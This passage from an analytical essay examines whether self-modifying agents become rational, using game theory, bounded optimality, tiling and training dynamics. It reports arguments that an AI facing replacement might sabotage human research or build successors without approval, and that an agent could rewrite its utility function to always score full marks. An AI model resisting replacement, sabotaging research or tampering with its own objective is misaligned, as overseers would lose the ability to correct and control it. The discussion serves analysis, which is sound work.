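Threats raise the same problem, except that if a threat works, the agent never has to carry it out. In the following game, an attacker decides whether to attack a defender, who then decides whether to give in or retaliate.

| What happens | Defender's points | Attacker's points |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10 | 0 |
| Attack, and the defender gives in | 6 | 3 |
| Attack, and the defender retaliates | 3 | −5 |

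After an attack, a defender that cares only about its points will give in, because it gets 6 points for giving in and 3 for retaliating. An attacker that knows this will attack and gain 3 points. But if the attacker knows that the defender will retaliate, it expects to lose 5 points and doesn't attack. The known retaliator therefore gets 10 points, 4 more than a defender that always makes the better choice after an attack.

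A defender gains nothing from a disposition to retaliate if attackers can't detect it. Suppose one defender in eight retaliates and attackers can't tell which. An attack then earns the attacker an average of 7/8 × 3 − 1/8 × 5 = 2 points, so attackers attack everyone, and the retaliator gets 3 points instead of the 6 it would have got by giving in. If more than three in eight retaliated, attackers would leave everyone alone, but the defenders that would have given in would get the same 10 points as the retaliators.

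Attackers may recognise a retaliator only some of the time. If they recognise one with probability p, and attack whenever they don't, the retaliator's average is 10p + 3(1 − p). This is more than 6 when p is above 3/7, or about 43%.

Some attackers may also be reckless or miscalculate, and attack a defender they know will retaliate. The defender must then choose between 3 points and 6, with nothing left to deter. David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, holds that it can be right to form the intention to retaliate but wrong to carry it out. He sees this as consistent because forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different actions.

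Gauthier had defended carrying out such threats, but he withdrew part of that defence in 1994. His new test is whether the agent is better off keeping the commitment than if it had never made one. Someone who drinks the toxin passes because they end up $990,000 ahead. A defender whose single threat has failed does not pass, because retaliating leaves it with 3 points and it would have had 6 without the threat. But Gauthier allows retaliation as part of a general policy, such as a firm's policy of answering its competitors' price cuts. Over ten encounters, a defender whose threats fail twice gets 8 × 10 + 2 × 3 = 86 points, against 60 for one that always gives in, so both retaliations are rational by Gauthier's test.

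### Which preferences survive when others can see them

Economists have studied a related question about evolution. If individuals act on their preferences, but separate payoffs determine how many offspring they leave, will those whose preferences match the payoffs win out?

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya found in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007) that the answer depends on how well individuals can observe each other's preferences. When they can't observe them, any stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could get a higher payoff by changing only their own choice. Every strict equilibrium, in which any such change would lower that person's payoff, is also stable. When they can observe them perfectly, a stable outcome has to be efficient, meaning no other strategy would give a higher payoff if everyone followed it.

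The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why it matters whether agents can see each other's preferences. Suppose two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets more than 3 and the other gets 0. In a population of betrayers, everyone gets 1. A newcomer that never betrays gets 0 from nearly everyone it meets, so it dies out. But if preferences are visible, a newcomer can betray the betrayers and cooperate only with others that share its preferences. It gets 1 from the betrayers, as they do from each other, and 3 from its own kind, so it spreads. Judged by payoffs alone, it makes a mistake each time it cooperates, because it would have got more by betraying its partner.

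The reliability of the observation also matters. Dekel and colleagues found that an inefficient strict equilibrium may stop being stable even if players only rarely see each other's preferences. Oliver Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that this is true only if those rare observations are accurate. If players receive a signal that carries almost no information, every strict equilibrium is stable, however often the signal arrives. An AI would gain little from constantly announcing its willingness to retaliate if an AI without that willingness could make the same announcements.

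### Shulman's exception

A self-modifying agent has another difficulty with deterrence. Suppose it installs a rule that makes it retaliate if attacked, but otherwise keeps its values. If it is attacked anyway, it would serve those values better by deleting the rule and giving in. An attacker that expects this has no reason to hold back, so the rule deters only if the agent can't delete it in time, or wouldn't want to.

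Omohundro reports a suggestion by Carl Shulman that an AI in a conflict might add a term to its utility function that values retribution against anyone who has harmed it, even when retaliating harms the AI itself, and then reveal its new preferences to the other side. The agent wouldn't want to undo this change. Omohundro lists it as one of three exceptions to his rule that AI systems will protect their utility functions from change.

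In the deterrence game, suppose the defender values retribution at 5 points. After an attack, retaliating is now worth 3 + 5 = 8 to it and giving in is still worth 6, so it will retaliate and does not want to delete its taste for retribution. It would still prefer peace, which is worth 10. If it valued retribution at less than 3 points, it would still give in. At more than 7, it would prefer an attack followed by revenge to peace, and might start provoking attackers.

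It is debatable whether this makes the agent irrational. Each act of retaliation loses 3 points by its old values but is the best choice available by its new ones. Duncan MacIntosh (2013) similarly argues that if forming an intention to retaliate would serve an agent's aim, it can be rational for the agent to replace that aim with one that retaliating would serve. Lewis objects in a footnote that if the implanted desire doesn't fit with the rest of what you want, acting on it is rational only in a minimal sense. His objection is weaker against an AI with a single utility function, which would weigh retribution against everything else it values.

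Shulman's exception is therefore clearer evidence against the claim that agents preserve their goals than against the claim that they become rational. But whenever deterrence failed, people who knew only the agent's original goals would see an agent that had become worse at pursuing them.

### Commitment races

If visible commitments are valuable, agents may hurry to make them. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver throws out the steering wheel where the other can see it, the other has to swerve or crash. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) discusses agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and give no weight to how a situation came about. He describes them as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone likely to give in and give in to any threat that is credible enough.

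An attacker can do the same in the deterrence game. Suppose it edits itself to attack regardless of retaliation, and the defender learns this before committing. The defender can no longer deter the attack, so it does best to give in. If each side commits before it learns about the other's commitment, the attacker loses 5 points and the defender gets only 3. By "before", Kokotajlo means before an agent learns what the other has done, even if the other acted earlier in time.

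Each agent would like everyone to think longer before committing, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the others, even though it then knows less. Kokotajlo gives the example of two AIs that resolve early on to punish bullies severely. They use slightly different mathematical rules for a fair bargain, so a demand that one considers reasonable counts as bullying to the other. When they meet many years later, they go to war. He doesn't claim this is the likely outcome, only that the stakes justify much more thought. People rarely end up in such fights, but they also find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas an AI could do so by changing its code. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but she couldn't make herself carry it out.

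Yudkowsky replied that sane agents wouldn't get into such races. Suppose he and another player can split $10, and the other player threatens to leave both with nothing unless he gets $6. Yudkowsky considers $5 fair, so he would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then expects slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5, so he gains nothing by demanding more than $5, however early he commits to the demand.

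This policy removes the incentive to bully, but each time Yudkowsky refuses, he gives up $4 that he could have had, much as a retaliator gives up 3 points. Kokotajlo agreed that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle these cases well, but observed that Yudkowsky's reasoning was not consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense. He worried that people might build AI systems that do reason in that consequentialist way, or that a system might commit itself at an early and foolish stage of its development.

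Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, doubted that anyone knew how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general theory. Dai had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and Yudkowsky agreed that he had no general solution himself. A later attempt, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), recommended that an agent not simulate its rival until it has committed itself. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument.

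Kokotajlo has since described a reason for hope. Bullying works against agents that always give in, but if many agents have defences against exploitation, a bully mostly gets into damaging fights, and the others may unite against it.

### Getting the benefit without the trait

An agent might not need an irrational trait if it can bind itself another way, such as by an enforceable contract. In Kavka's story, your son suggests that you sign an agreement to give everything you own to your least favourite political party if you don't drink the toxin. You would then have an excellent reason to drink it, so you would have no trouble intending to. The billionaire's terms rule out such arrangements, but most real opponents can't prevent them. Lewis mentions similar devices, including automatic retaliation and staking one's reputation on a threat.

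The defender in the deterrence game could deposit 4 points with a third party and agree to forfeit them if it ever gives in. Giving in would then leave it with 2 points and retaliating with 3, so even a defender that cared only about its points would retaliate. This works if attackers know about the contract, if the third party can tell whether the defender gave in, and if nobody can cancel the contract after an attack. The last condition is hard to meet because, after an attack, the defender could offer the third party 1 point to release it from the contract. If it then gave in, the defender would end up with 5 points instead of 3, and the third party with 1 instead of none.

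A different decision theory might make the contract unnecessary. An agent that chooses the best overall policy and then sticks to it will retaliate, because that policy brings it 10 points whenever it works. Gauthier would call this agent fully rational, while Parfit and Lewis would say that retaliating is still a mistake. Either way, the agent behaves like the retaliator in the game, and its policy works only if others can recognise it and respond to it. If nobody can check how an AI makes decisions, a better decision theory leaves it no safer than the hidden retaliator. If its rivals have already committed to attacking, the theory may lead it into a fight.

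Neither a contract nor a policy of action helps when the reward depends on how the agent thinks rather than on what it will choose. Gauthier, for example, imagines a demon who rewards people for holding certain false beliefs about rationality.

If the robber had known the man with the safe as someone who never gives in to threats, threatening him would have been pointless. If the robber had also known him as someone who always keeps his word, a promise not to go to the police might have removed the reason to kill him. But the man had only five minutes to convince a stranger of both, whereas the drug took effect within seconds.

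## Whether an agent with limited means can reason its way to rationality

An agent may keep an irrational trait because it would lose more by repairing the trait than by keeping it. The earlier example assumed that the agent already knew how much computation the repair would use and how likely it was to go wrong. A real agent would have to estimate both, which also takes computation.

### Deciding how long to decide

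Suppose an agent suspects that its forecasts of delivery times are biased. Checking its past forecasts would take an hour, which is worthwhile only if the bias is large. The agent could roughly estimate the bias in six minutes, but that may also be a waste of time, and working out whether it is would take another thirty seconds. Every decision about how long to think can raise another decision of the same kind.

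The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that a rational agent should maximize expected utility after allowing for the time and effort that deliberation takes. Russell and Subramanian interpret this as metalevel rationality, which is seldom practical because choosing what to compute is itself a computation. An agent can still reason approximately about its own reasoning, which is called metareasoning. A chess program with a fixed limit on how far it looks ahead does this crudely. Griffiths (2019), in *Humans*, describes a more flexible method that treats thinking as a series of choices. After each computation, the agent either performs another or stops and acts, and it can learn from experience which to do. Once it has learned a rule for stopping, it can follow the rule without deliberating each time about whether to follow it.

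Bounded optimality ends the regress by optimizing whole programs instead of single decisions. Russell and Subramanian give an example with three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and return answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. These procedures could be used to read postcodes in a mail-sorting machine, which must send each letter to a bin before the next one arrives. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the following ten seconds. The 7-second procedure gives the best answers but finishes in time for only 30% of letters, so it averages 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 per letter. The 5-second procedure finishes in time for half of them and averages 0.25, and no sequence of the three procedures does better. The designer does this calculation once, and the machine then runs the 5-second procedure on every letter without calculating how long to spend on it.

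A self-improving agent must do its own search for the best program. Russell and Subramanian calculate that a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. They say they cannot yet identify which of these programs is best at tournament chess.

They do have a remedy for part of the problem. An agent that doesn't know how much time it has can run the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, then four, then eight, and use the best answer it has when time runs out. In their example, this sequence does better than a program designed for the actual deadlines if it runs on a machine four times as fast. The agent doesn't have to work out how long to think, but someone still has to supply the program for each deadline.

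### When one sample is enough

An agent may review a habit competently and still have good reason to keep it. *One and Done* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) examines why people often seem to make decisions after considering only one or a few samples of what might be true, such as an imagined outcome or a remembered case. Using so few samples can be optimal if each one takes time, even though the number looks inadequate.

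Suppose an agent faces a long series of choices between two options and earns a point for each right answer. Each sample points to the right option with probability 0.7, and the agent goes with the majority. With three samples, the agent is right with probability 0.784, the sum of 0.343 (all three samples are right) and 0.441 (exactly two are). Each decision takes 1 unit of time, plus 0.2 for each sample.

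| Samples | Chance of being right | Time per decision | Points per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.2 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 1.6 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 2.0 | 0.42 |

The agent earns the most by taking one sample, even though it is then wrong three times in ten. With unlimited time, it would keep sampling until it was almost always right, so by the standard of perfect rationality it is systematically hasty. But if it reviewed this policy and calculated correctly, it would still take only one sample.

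This depends on the figures. If the agent also lost 2 points for each wrong answer, five samples would be the best of the three choices. Three samples would also be better than one if the fixed part of a decision took more than about sixteen times as long as a sample. So a competent review would leave some biases in place, but a change in the agent's tasks or hardware could give it a reason to drop them.

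### Biases that make good use of limited means

*Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) turns this kind of reasoning into a general method for explaining human thought. A researcher works out which computations a mind can perform and how much time or effort each one takes. The researcher then finds the strategy that best balances good results against that time and effort, and compares it with what people do. Lieder (2020) bases the approach on bounded optimality, and redefines human rationality as following the strategies that make the best use of the mind's limited resources.

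Griffiths applies this to people's exaggerated fear of rare disasters, such as shark attacks. Suppose a swim is worth 1 point, except that one swim in a thousand ends in disaster and loses 1,000. On average, a swim is worth almost zero. A swimmer who imagines ten swims, with disaster as likely as it really is, will usually imagine ten pleasant ones and estimate the value at 1 point. But if one of the ten is a disaster, the estimate drops to about −99.

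The swimmer can get steadier estimates by imagining each outcome in proportion to its probability times the size of its gain or loss. Disasters then come to mind about half the time. If the swimmer gives each imagined disaster less weight to compensate, most estimates fall within about a point of the truth. The swimmer still overestimates the danger on average, but is much less likely to make a huge error. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* proposes on similar grounds that the availability bias, the tendency to judge events by how easily they come to mind, may be a rational use of limited time.

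A bias can also make up for a limit. Griffiths mentions a person planning a twenty-year career who can think only five years ahead and does better by being optimistic. Suppose that training for a job has a downside of 6 points and a 50% chance of leading to a post worth 10 points in the first five years and another 10 later. The training is worth 0.5 × 20 − 6 = 4 points. Someone who sees only five years ahead would value it at 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1 point and turn it down. If they believed the chance was 70%, they would value it at 0.7 × 10 − 6 = 1 point and accept.

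This person would do worse if they corrected the optimism without also lengthening the plan. An agent that fixes its flaws one at a time therefore needs to know how each flaw interacts with the others, and working that out makes a competent review even longer.

### Simple rules and small samples

When data are scarce, a biased rule can also do better than an unbiased one, even with unlimited computation. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton argued in 2009 that simple rules often predict better than complicated ones because the simple rules' predictions vary less from one sample of data to another. They relied on the standard statistical result that a prediction's average squared error is the sum of its squared bias, its variance and noise that no rule can remove.

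Suppose a delivery route takes 56 minutes on average, but individual trips vary around this with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. Other routes average 50 minutes. A forecaster who has seen four trips can estimate the route's average in two ways:

- Taking the average of the four trips has no bias and a variance of 100/4 = 25, so the expected squared error is 25.
- Going halfway between that average and 50 gives an estimate that is 3 minutes too low on average, but cuts the variance to a quarter. The expected squared error is 3² + 25/4 = 15.25.

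After a hundred trips, the plain average has an expected squared error of 1 and the halfway rule 9.25, so the forecaster should switch.

Simsek and Buckmann (2015), in *Learning From Small Samples*, found that people or programs can learn useful simple rules from a few training examples. They found substantial progress with all three kinds of rule they studied: rules that rely on a single clue, rules that go through the clues one at a time, and rules that weight every clue equally.

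In statistics, though, "bias" means only an estimate's average distance from the truth, and a fully rational agent may accept some of it. If the forecaster has good reason to think that most routes take about 50 minutes, the evidence supports pulling the estimate towards 50. A self-examining agent would therefore be wrong to remove every statistical bias it found, but such cases are weaker evidence that it would keep anything irrational.

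### Whether these accounts can excuse any error

Critics reply that explanations of this kind can make any error look sensible, because a theorist who observes a mistake can usually find some limit on thinking that would make it optimal. For example, people give too much weight to rare events in some experiments and too little in others. The theorist can attribute the overweighting to the usefulness of imagining disasters, and the underweighting to small samples that happen to miss the rare events. The problem resembles Shah's point that any behaviour maximizes some utility function.

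When Griffiths presented his account, the political scientist Robert Axelrod pointed out that people eat too much sugar and fat even after learning that it harms them. A shortage of computation does not explain this. Griffiths agreed that his approach does not cover all suboptimal behaviour.

The criticism is fair when nobody has measured the costs independently. But a theorist who fixes the costs in advance can make testable predictions. In the sampling example, suppose faster hardware cuts the time per sample from 0.2 to 0.02. Seven samples would then be best, earning 0.77 points per unit of time, compared with 0.69 for one. An agent that had taken only one sample to save time would take more once it had a chance to adjust. If it still took only one, limited time would no longer explain its choice.

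### Self-modification by a perfect agent

The agents discussed so far had to decide whether a repair was worth making, but an agent that makes a repair also has to get it right. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent can safely have the power to rewrite itself.

In their model, the agent chooses an action at each time step, along with the policy it will follow at the next step. A policy is a rule that picks an action given everything that has happened so far. In another version, the agent chooses its next utility function instead of its next policy. Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1, which the agent multiplies by a discount factor γ for every step of delay, so its total expected utility is at most 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9. Rewriting itself has no direct effect on the world, and the agent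 neither likes nor dislikes it for its own sake.

Whether this power does harm depends on how the agent evaluates its future. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess-playing program that finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

- A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. It uses the bug, because it can then expect full marks whatever happens on the board.
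- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now however it rewrites itself. It is indifferent to using the bug, so it may ruin its chess by accident.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts what its rewritten self would actually do. It foresees that it would stop trying to win, and leaves the bug alone.

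Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will do just as well by its original utility function. The agent would not choose a policy that acted worse in any situation it might meet, because that choice would have a lower expected value. A policy it adopts may still contain bad instructions for situations that will never arise. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion for agents that modify themselves only when they expect a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues drop that restriction, so their agent may make pointless changes but not harmful ones.

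The theorem is little help in predicting whether an irrational agent would repair itself, because the realistic agent already acts optimally by its own beliefs and knows the consequences of every change. Those beliefs may still be wrong. Everitt and colleagues note that exploring typically lowers an agent's expected utility, so a realistic agent that explores may rewrite itself to stop, which would make it less likely to discover its mistakes.

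### Small errors that grow

In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) took the same model and made the agent imperfect in four ways. They calculated how much of the value still available at step t the agent could lose in the worst case. The last column of the table uses an error of ε = 0.01 and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, so the most the agent could lose is 10.

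| Imperfection | Largest loss at step t | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Its choices can be worth up to ε less than the best | ε/γ^(t−1), up to 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at step 1, all 10 by step 67 |
| Its utility function is wrong by up to ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 at every step |
| Its beliefs are wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 at every step |
| It discounts the future too steeply | A limit set by its discount factor and the correct one | No growth over time |

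Only imperfect choice gets worse over time, because an agent that chooses imperfectly can adopt a worse policy and then use it to make later choices. An agent that has slightly wrong beliefs but chooses flawlessly never adopts a policy that looks worse by those beliefs, so its losses stay within the same limit.

The possible loss grows because the agent discounts the future. At the first step, a loss at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) times its size. With γ at 0.9, a loss of 1 point at step 45 counts for about 0.01 at the start, which is within the agent's margin of error. The possible loss grows about tenfold every 22 steps, and by step 67 the agent may lose everything it could still achieve. An equally imperfect agent that couldn't rewrite itself would never lose more than 0.01 at any step.

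This counts against Omohundro's expectation that self-modification will make agents more rational, because every real agent sometimes fails to find the best action. But the result is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues stress that they have not shown that such agents will actually do this badly. They also assume that the agent can make any change to itself at any time and that nobody can correct it. If the agent's discounting reflects what it cares about, it loses no more than 0.01 by its own standards at the start. The deterioration matters to someone who cares about the later steps for their own sake, as the agent's designers might.

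An agent that knew it was fallible might be more reluctant to rewrite itself. Tětek and colleagues concluded that this knowledge would not necessarily help in their model, because the agent would reason about its errors with the same error-prone process.

### Proving that a successor reasons soundly

An agent could try to avoid such errors by making only changes it can prove are good. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a theoretical program like this, the Gödel machine, which rewrites its code only after proving that the new version will serve its current utility function better. But a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 limits what an agent can prove about a successor that reasons the same way.

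Let T be a consistent set of axioms and rules that is strong enough for arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true" for some statement P, then T also proves P. For instance, if T proved "if T proves that 1 = 2, then 1 = 2", it would also prove that 1 = 2. Because T is consistent, it cannot prove that 1 = 2, so it cannot prove even this conditional.

Suppose an agent that reasons in the formal system T wants to build a successor that also reasons in T and acts only after proving the action safe. The agent can't foresee which actions the successor will consider. To approve the successor in advance, it would have to prove, for every possible action, that if T proves the action safe, then the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. An agent with consistent logic and accurate information therefore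 can't give this approval, even though its successor's reasoning is as good as its own.

An agent that requires proof could approve a successor with weaker logic, because a strong system can often prove that a weaker one is sound. But that successor could approve only a still weaker one, so the logic would weaken with each generation. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff used the term "tiling" for agents that can approve successors of the same kind as themselves, and found only partial solutions to this problem. Later work by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues showed that a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, instead of requiring proof, can come to trust its own future beliefs.

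How much this matters depends on how much certainty an agent demands. Engineers routinely install software without proving it correct, and an AI could likewise test its successor on ten thousand problems and accept the remaining risk. But the agent has to judge the answers itself, so an agent that is certain 51 is prime would fail a successor for correctly saying it isn't.

In *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, Krueger takes the tiling problem as a hint that an agent may be unable to endorse a form of reasoning that differs in kind from its own. He compares self-improvement to repeatedly adding one in the ordinal numbers, which extend counting past the finite. After all the finite numbers comes ω, the first infinite ordinal, and then ω + 1. To reach ω + 1 by adding one, one must start at ω. Similarly, an agent might improve forever without reaching a kind of rationality it lacked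 at the start.

The analogy describes what a limit would be like, but doesn't establish that there is one. Krueger himself doubts that rationality lies on a single scale. His limit applies only to changes that an agent makes by its own reasoning. He expects that random changes and evolutionary pressure may push AI systems past it. Engineers can also retrain a system without its approval.

### Whether an agent would want a better successor

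Even an agent that could improve itself might choose not to. Salib argues that a more capable successor threatens the AI that builds it for the same reasons that advanced AI threatens humans. The successor may have different goals, and it would be better at pursuing them.

Giving the successor the same training might not prevent this. Suppose training rewarded an AI for making paperclips, and the AI came to value bending metal into that shape because bending was how it earned the reward. It then trains a stronger successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting paperclips is faster and comes to value casting. It makes more paperclips, but from the original AI's point of view it wastes metal that could have been bent. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers trained a program to open chests with keys when keys were scarce. When they gave it twice as many keys as chests,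 it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

Exact copies may not solve the problem either. If the AI values only metal it bends itself, each copy will value only its own bending, and the copies will compete for metal.

Salib expects AI systems to understand this danger before they can remove it. Seeing the risk takes less skill than improving an AI, which in turn takes less skill than making sure the improved version shares one's goals. He notes that most people can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, few can advance the technology, and nobody has worked out how to give AI the right goals. An AI of roughly human ability would therefore prefer to wait, and Salib predicts that progress will level off for a time at about that point, at least if the decision is left to the AIs. He accepts that humans may push ahead anyway and that AIs might race one another, though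 he thinks AIs could cooperate better than people do if they could read each other's code.

The best reply is that Salib's argument applies mainly to retraining, while Omohundro's was about repairs. An AI that corrects a faulty forecast or fixes the date from which it discounts is not training a new agent with different goals. Salib himself considers faster hardware relatively low-risk, and it would be enough to make the agent in the sampling example less hasty.

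Even for retraining, the AI has to weigh the danger against the gain. Suppose it expects to achieve 100 points as it is, 300 through a successor that shares its goals, and nothing through one that doesn't. It should build the successor if the chance of shared goals is above one in three. Salib also expects humans to stop running old models once they have better ones, and suggests that this would give an AI a reason to sabotage their research. But it could also give the AI a reason to risk building a successor. If the AI has an 80% chance of being replaced before it achieves anything, it can expect only 20 points by staying as it is, and the threshold for building the successor falls to one in fifteen.

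## How training and environment shape an artificial agent's dispositions

In Salib's example, an AI values bending metal because training rewarded it for doing so. Critics of Omohundro's argument can explain every disposition an artificial agent has, rational or not, in the same way. The critics' argument has four premises.

1. An optimization process, such as the training of a neural network, gives the agent its dispositions.
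2. That process corrects only what lowers the agent's score during training.
3. An irrational trait that loses no points in training can therefore persist.
4. The wish to correct one's own irrationality is one more disposition, and training may not have produced it.

The fruit agent has circular preferences. If nobody offers it a quince during training, its preferences about quinces never affect its score, so training neither corrects nor preserves them. They might still change by accident while the agent learns something else. The third premise therefore establishes only that such traits can last.

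### When false alarms cost little

Training rewards some traits that look irrational. Suppose an AI watches a building for fires, and it loses 100 points for missing a fire and 1 point for a false alarm. If the probability of a fire is p, staying silent loses 100p points on average, and sounding the alarm loses 1 − p. Sounding the alarm is better when 100p is greater than 1 − p, so the AI should do it whenever p is above 1/101, or just under 1%.

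This AI is right to sound the alarm when the probability of danger is 2%, even though 49 out of 50 such alarms will be false. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses this reasoning to explain why pain, vomiting and anxiety so often occur when there is no danger. He adds that better information allows fewer false alarms without reducing safety. A more capable detector would therefore seem less easily alarmed even if it had never reconsidered its policy.

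Now suppose the owners install sprinklers, so that a missed fire loses the AI only 1 point. The AI should now sound the alarm only when a fire is more likely than not. If it keeps the threshold that was best in training, it loses an average of 0.98 points each time it sounds the alarm at a 2% chance of fire, compared with 0.02 if it stays silent.

Two different agents could have learned that policy. One correctly estimates the probability of a fire at 2% and sounds the alarm because its threshold is low. The other believes the probability is 67% and sounds the alarm whenever it thinks a fire is more likely than not. If the second agent inflates every probability p to 100p/(100p + 1 − p), the two agents always act alike, but only the second has false beliefs. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) studied this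 difference with a model and a behavioural experiment. Both supported the conclusion that when one kind of error is worse than another, people make more of the milder errors to avoid the worse ones. In the model, a cognitive bias could also distort beliefs, but unless the bias was strong, beliefs often evolved in the right direction.

Engineers sometimes deliberately build false beliefs into a model. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) examined the common practice of training a classifier with penalties that match the harm its errors would do to people. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, in some runs giving pneumonia cases 99 times the weight of other cases. With the standard penalty for probability forecasts, this weighting would lead a network to report a true probability of 1% as 50%.

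Autor and colleagues compared these networks with others trained without the weights, whose predictions they adjusted afterwards. The adjusted networks did better throughout training and in every run, even by the weighted measure. Adjusting afterwards also worked better in a second test, on a standard set of images. Autor and colleagues explain that the weights encourage the right choices but reduce the incentive to learn. A network that already reports a high probability for nearly every doubtful X-ray gains little by telling those X-rays apart. Training can thus leave a system with a distorted picture of the world that doesn't even serve the engineers' purpose in distorting it.

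### Natural selection and circular choices

Natural selection can favour inconsistent choices, even though it has had far longer than any training run to remove them. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) shows that an animal that gains food at the highest possible rate can have circular preferences. It can also violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule that adding an option should not change which of the others one prefers. According to BioEd Online's *Why irrational choices can be rational*, for some foods and some chances of their appearing or vanishing, the best policy is to choose B over A, C over B, and A over C.

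The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* compares the animal to a property developer who renovates and sells one house at a time. Suppose the developer has four months left to work and knows the following about three houses.

| House | Time to renovate | Profit | Still for sale next month? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 month | £30,000 | No |
| B | 4 months | £80,000 | No |
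| C | 3 months | £90,000 | Yes |

If only A and B are for sale, the developer should buy B. If only B and C are for sale, the developer should buy C. If only A and C are for sale, the developer should buy A, because C will still be available next month and the two together earn £120,000. These choices form a cycle, like the animal's. If all three houses are for sale, the developer should also start with A, so the presence of C reverses the choice between A and B.

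The developer isn't making a mistake, because the real options are plans for the whole four months, and the developer ranks those consistently by profit. The choices look circular only when an observer treats each purchase as if nothing came after it.

The developer would make a real mistake by keeping the habit after circumstances changed. If there were time for only one more house, buying A instead of C would lose £60,000. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, discuss this kind of failure in animals, in which a rule that works well in the environment where it evolved does badly in a new one. An animal given a single choice in a laboratory may be in the same position as a developer with time for only one house.

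These results show what selection can favour, but circular choices seem to be uncommon. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* reports that such violations of transitivity are relatively scarce in both. *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues, 2017) found that male flies ranked a varied set of females consistently and produced more offspring as a result. Selection can produce consistent choices when they bring more food or offspring, but it doesn't favour consistency for its own sake.

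### A learner that ignores its own influence

The learning algorithm also affects which ways of scoring well a system will discover. Krueger observed in *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* that image classifiers don't tamper with their tests to score better. This is because the algorithm adjusts the network after each batch of photographs to reduce its error on that batch, without accounting for the network's influence on which photographs come next. Krueger describes the classifier as blind to this strategy by construction.

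Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested how easily this blindness could disappear. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its future data. An incentive to cause such a shift is hidden from a learner if the shift would raise its score but the learner wouldn't learn to cause it, even with unlimited capacity and experience.

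In one of their tests, a program predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each if the program doesn't use its predictions to influence later numbers. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second becomes exactly zero at the next step. If each number has a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an average total squared error of 2 per step. Predicting just over 0.5 for the first number and zero for the second every time lowers this to about 1.25.

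In the other test, an agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own past self and receives these rewards:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating at the current step, but an agent that always defects gets −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. The researchers set the learning algorithm to count only the present reward because they wanted a myopic agent that defects. A myopic agent has no incentive to change its future data.

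The ordinary algorithms behaved as intended in both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth and randomly varies the settings that control how they learn. With large populations, the learners often sacrificed present performance to improve their future data. The researchers hadn't changed the score, and each learner still adjusted itself myopically between rounds of copying, but the outer loop kept the learners that happened to have made their own future easier.

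This happened even when the outer loop acted after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so it tends to have a high score when the copying happens. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, sometimes failed for a similar reason without any outer loop. It mostly cooperated just after cooperating and defected just after defecting, so it was largely comparing a reward of 0 with one of −0.5. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

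The researchers tried context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so a learner that cooperates improves the next step for a rival instead of itself. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of the ordinary algorithms, although with ten learners and copying after every step, cooperation still sometimes reached 20%.

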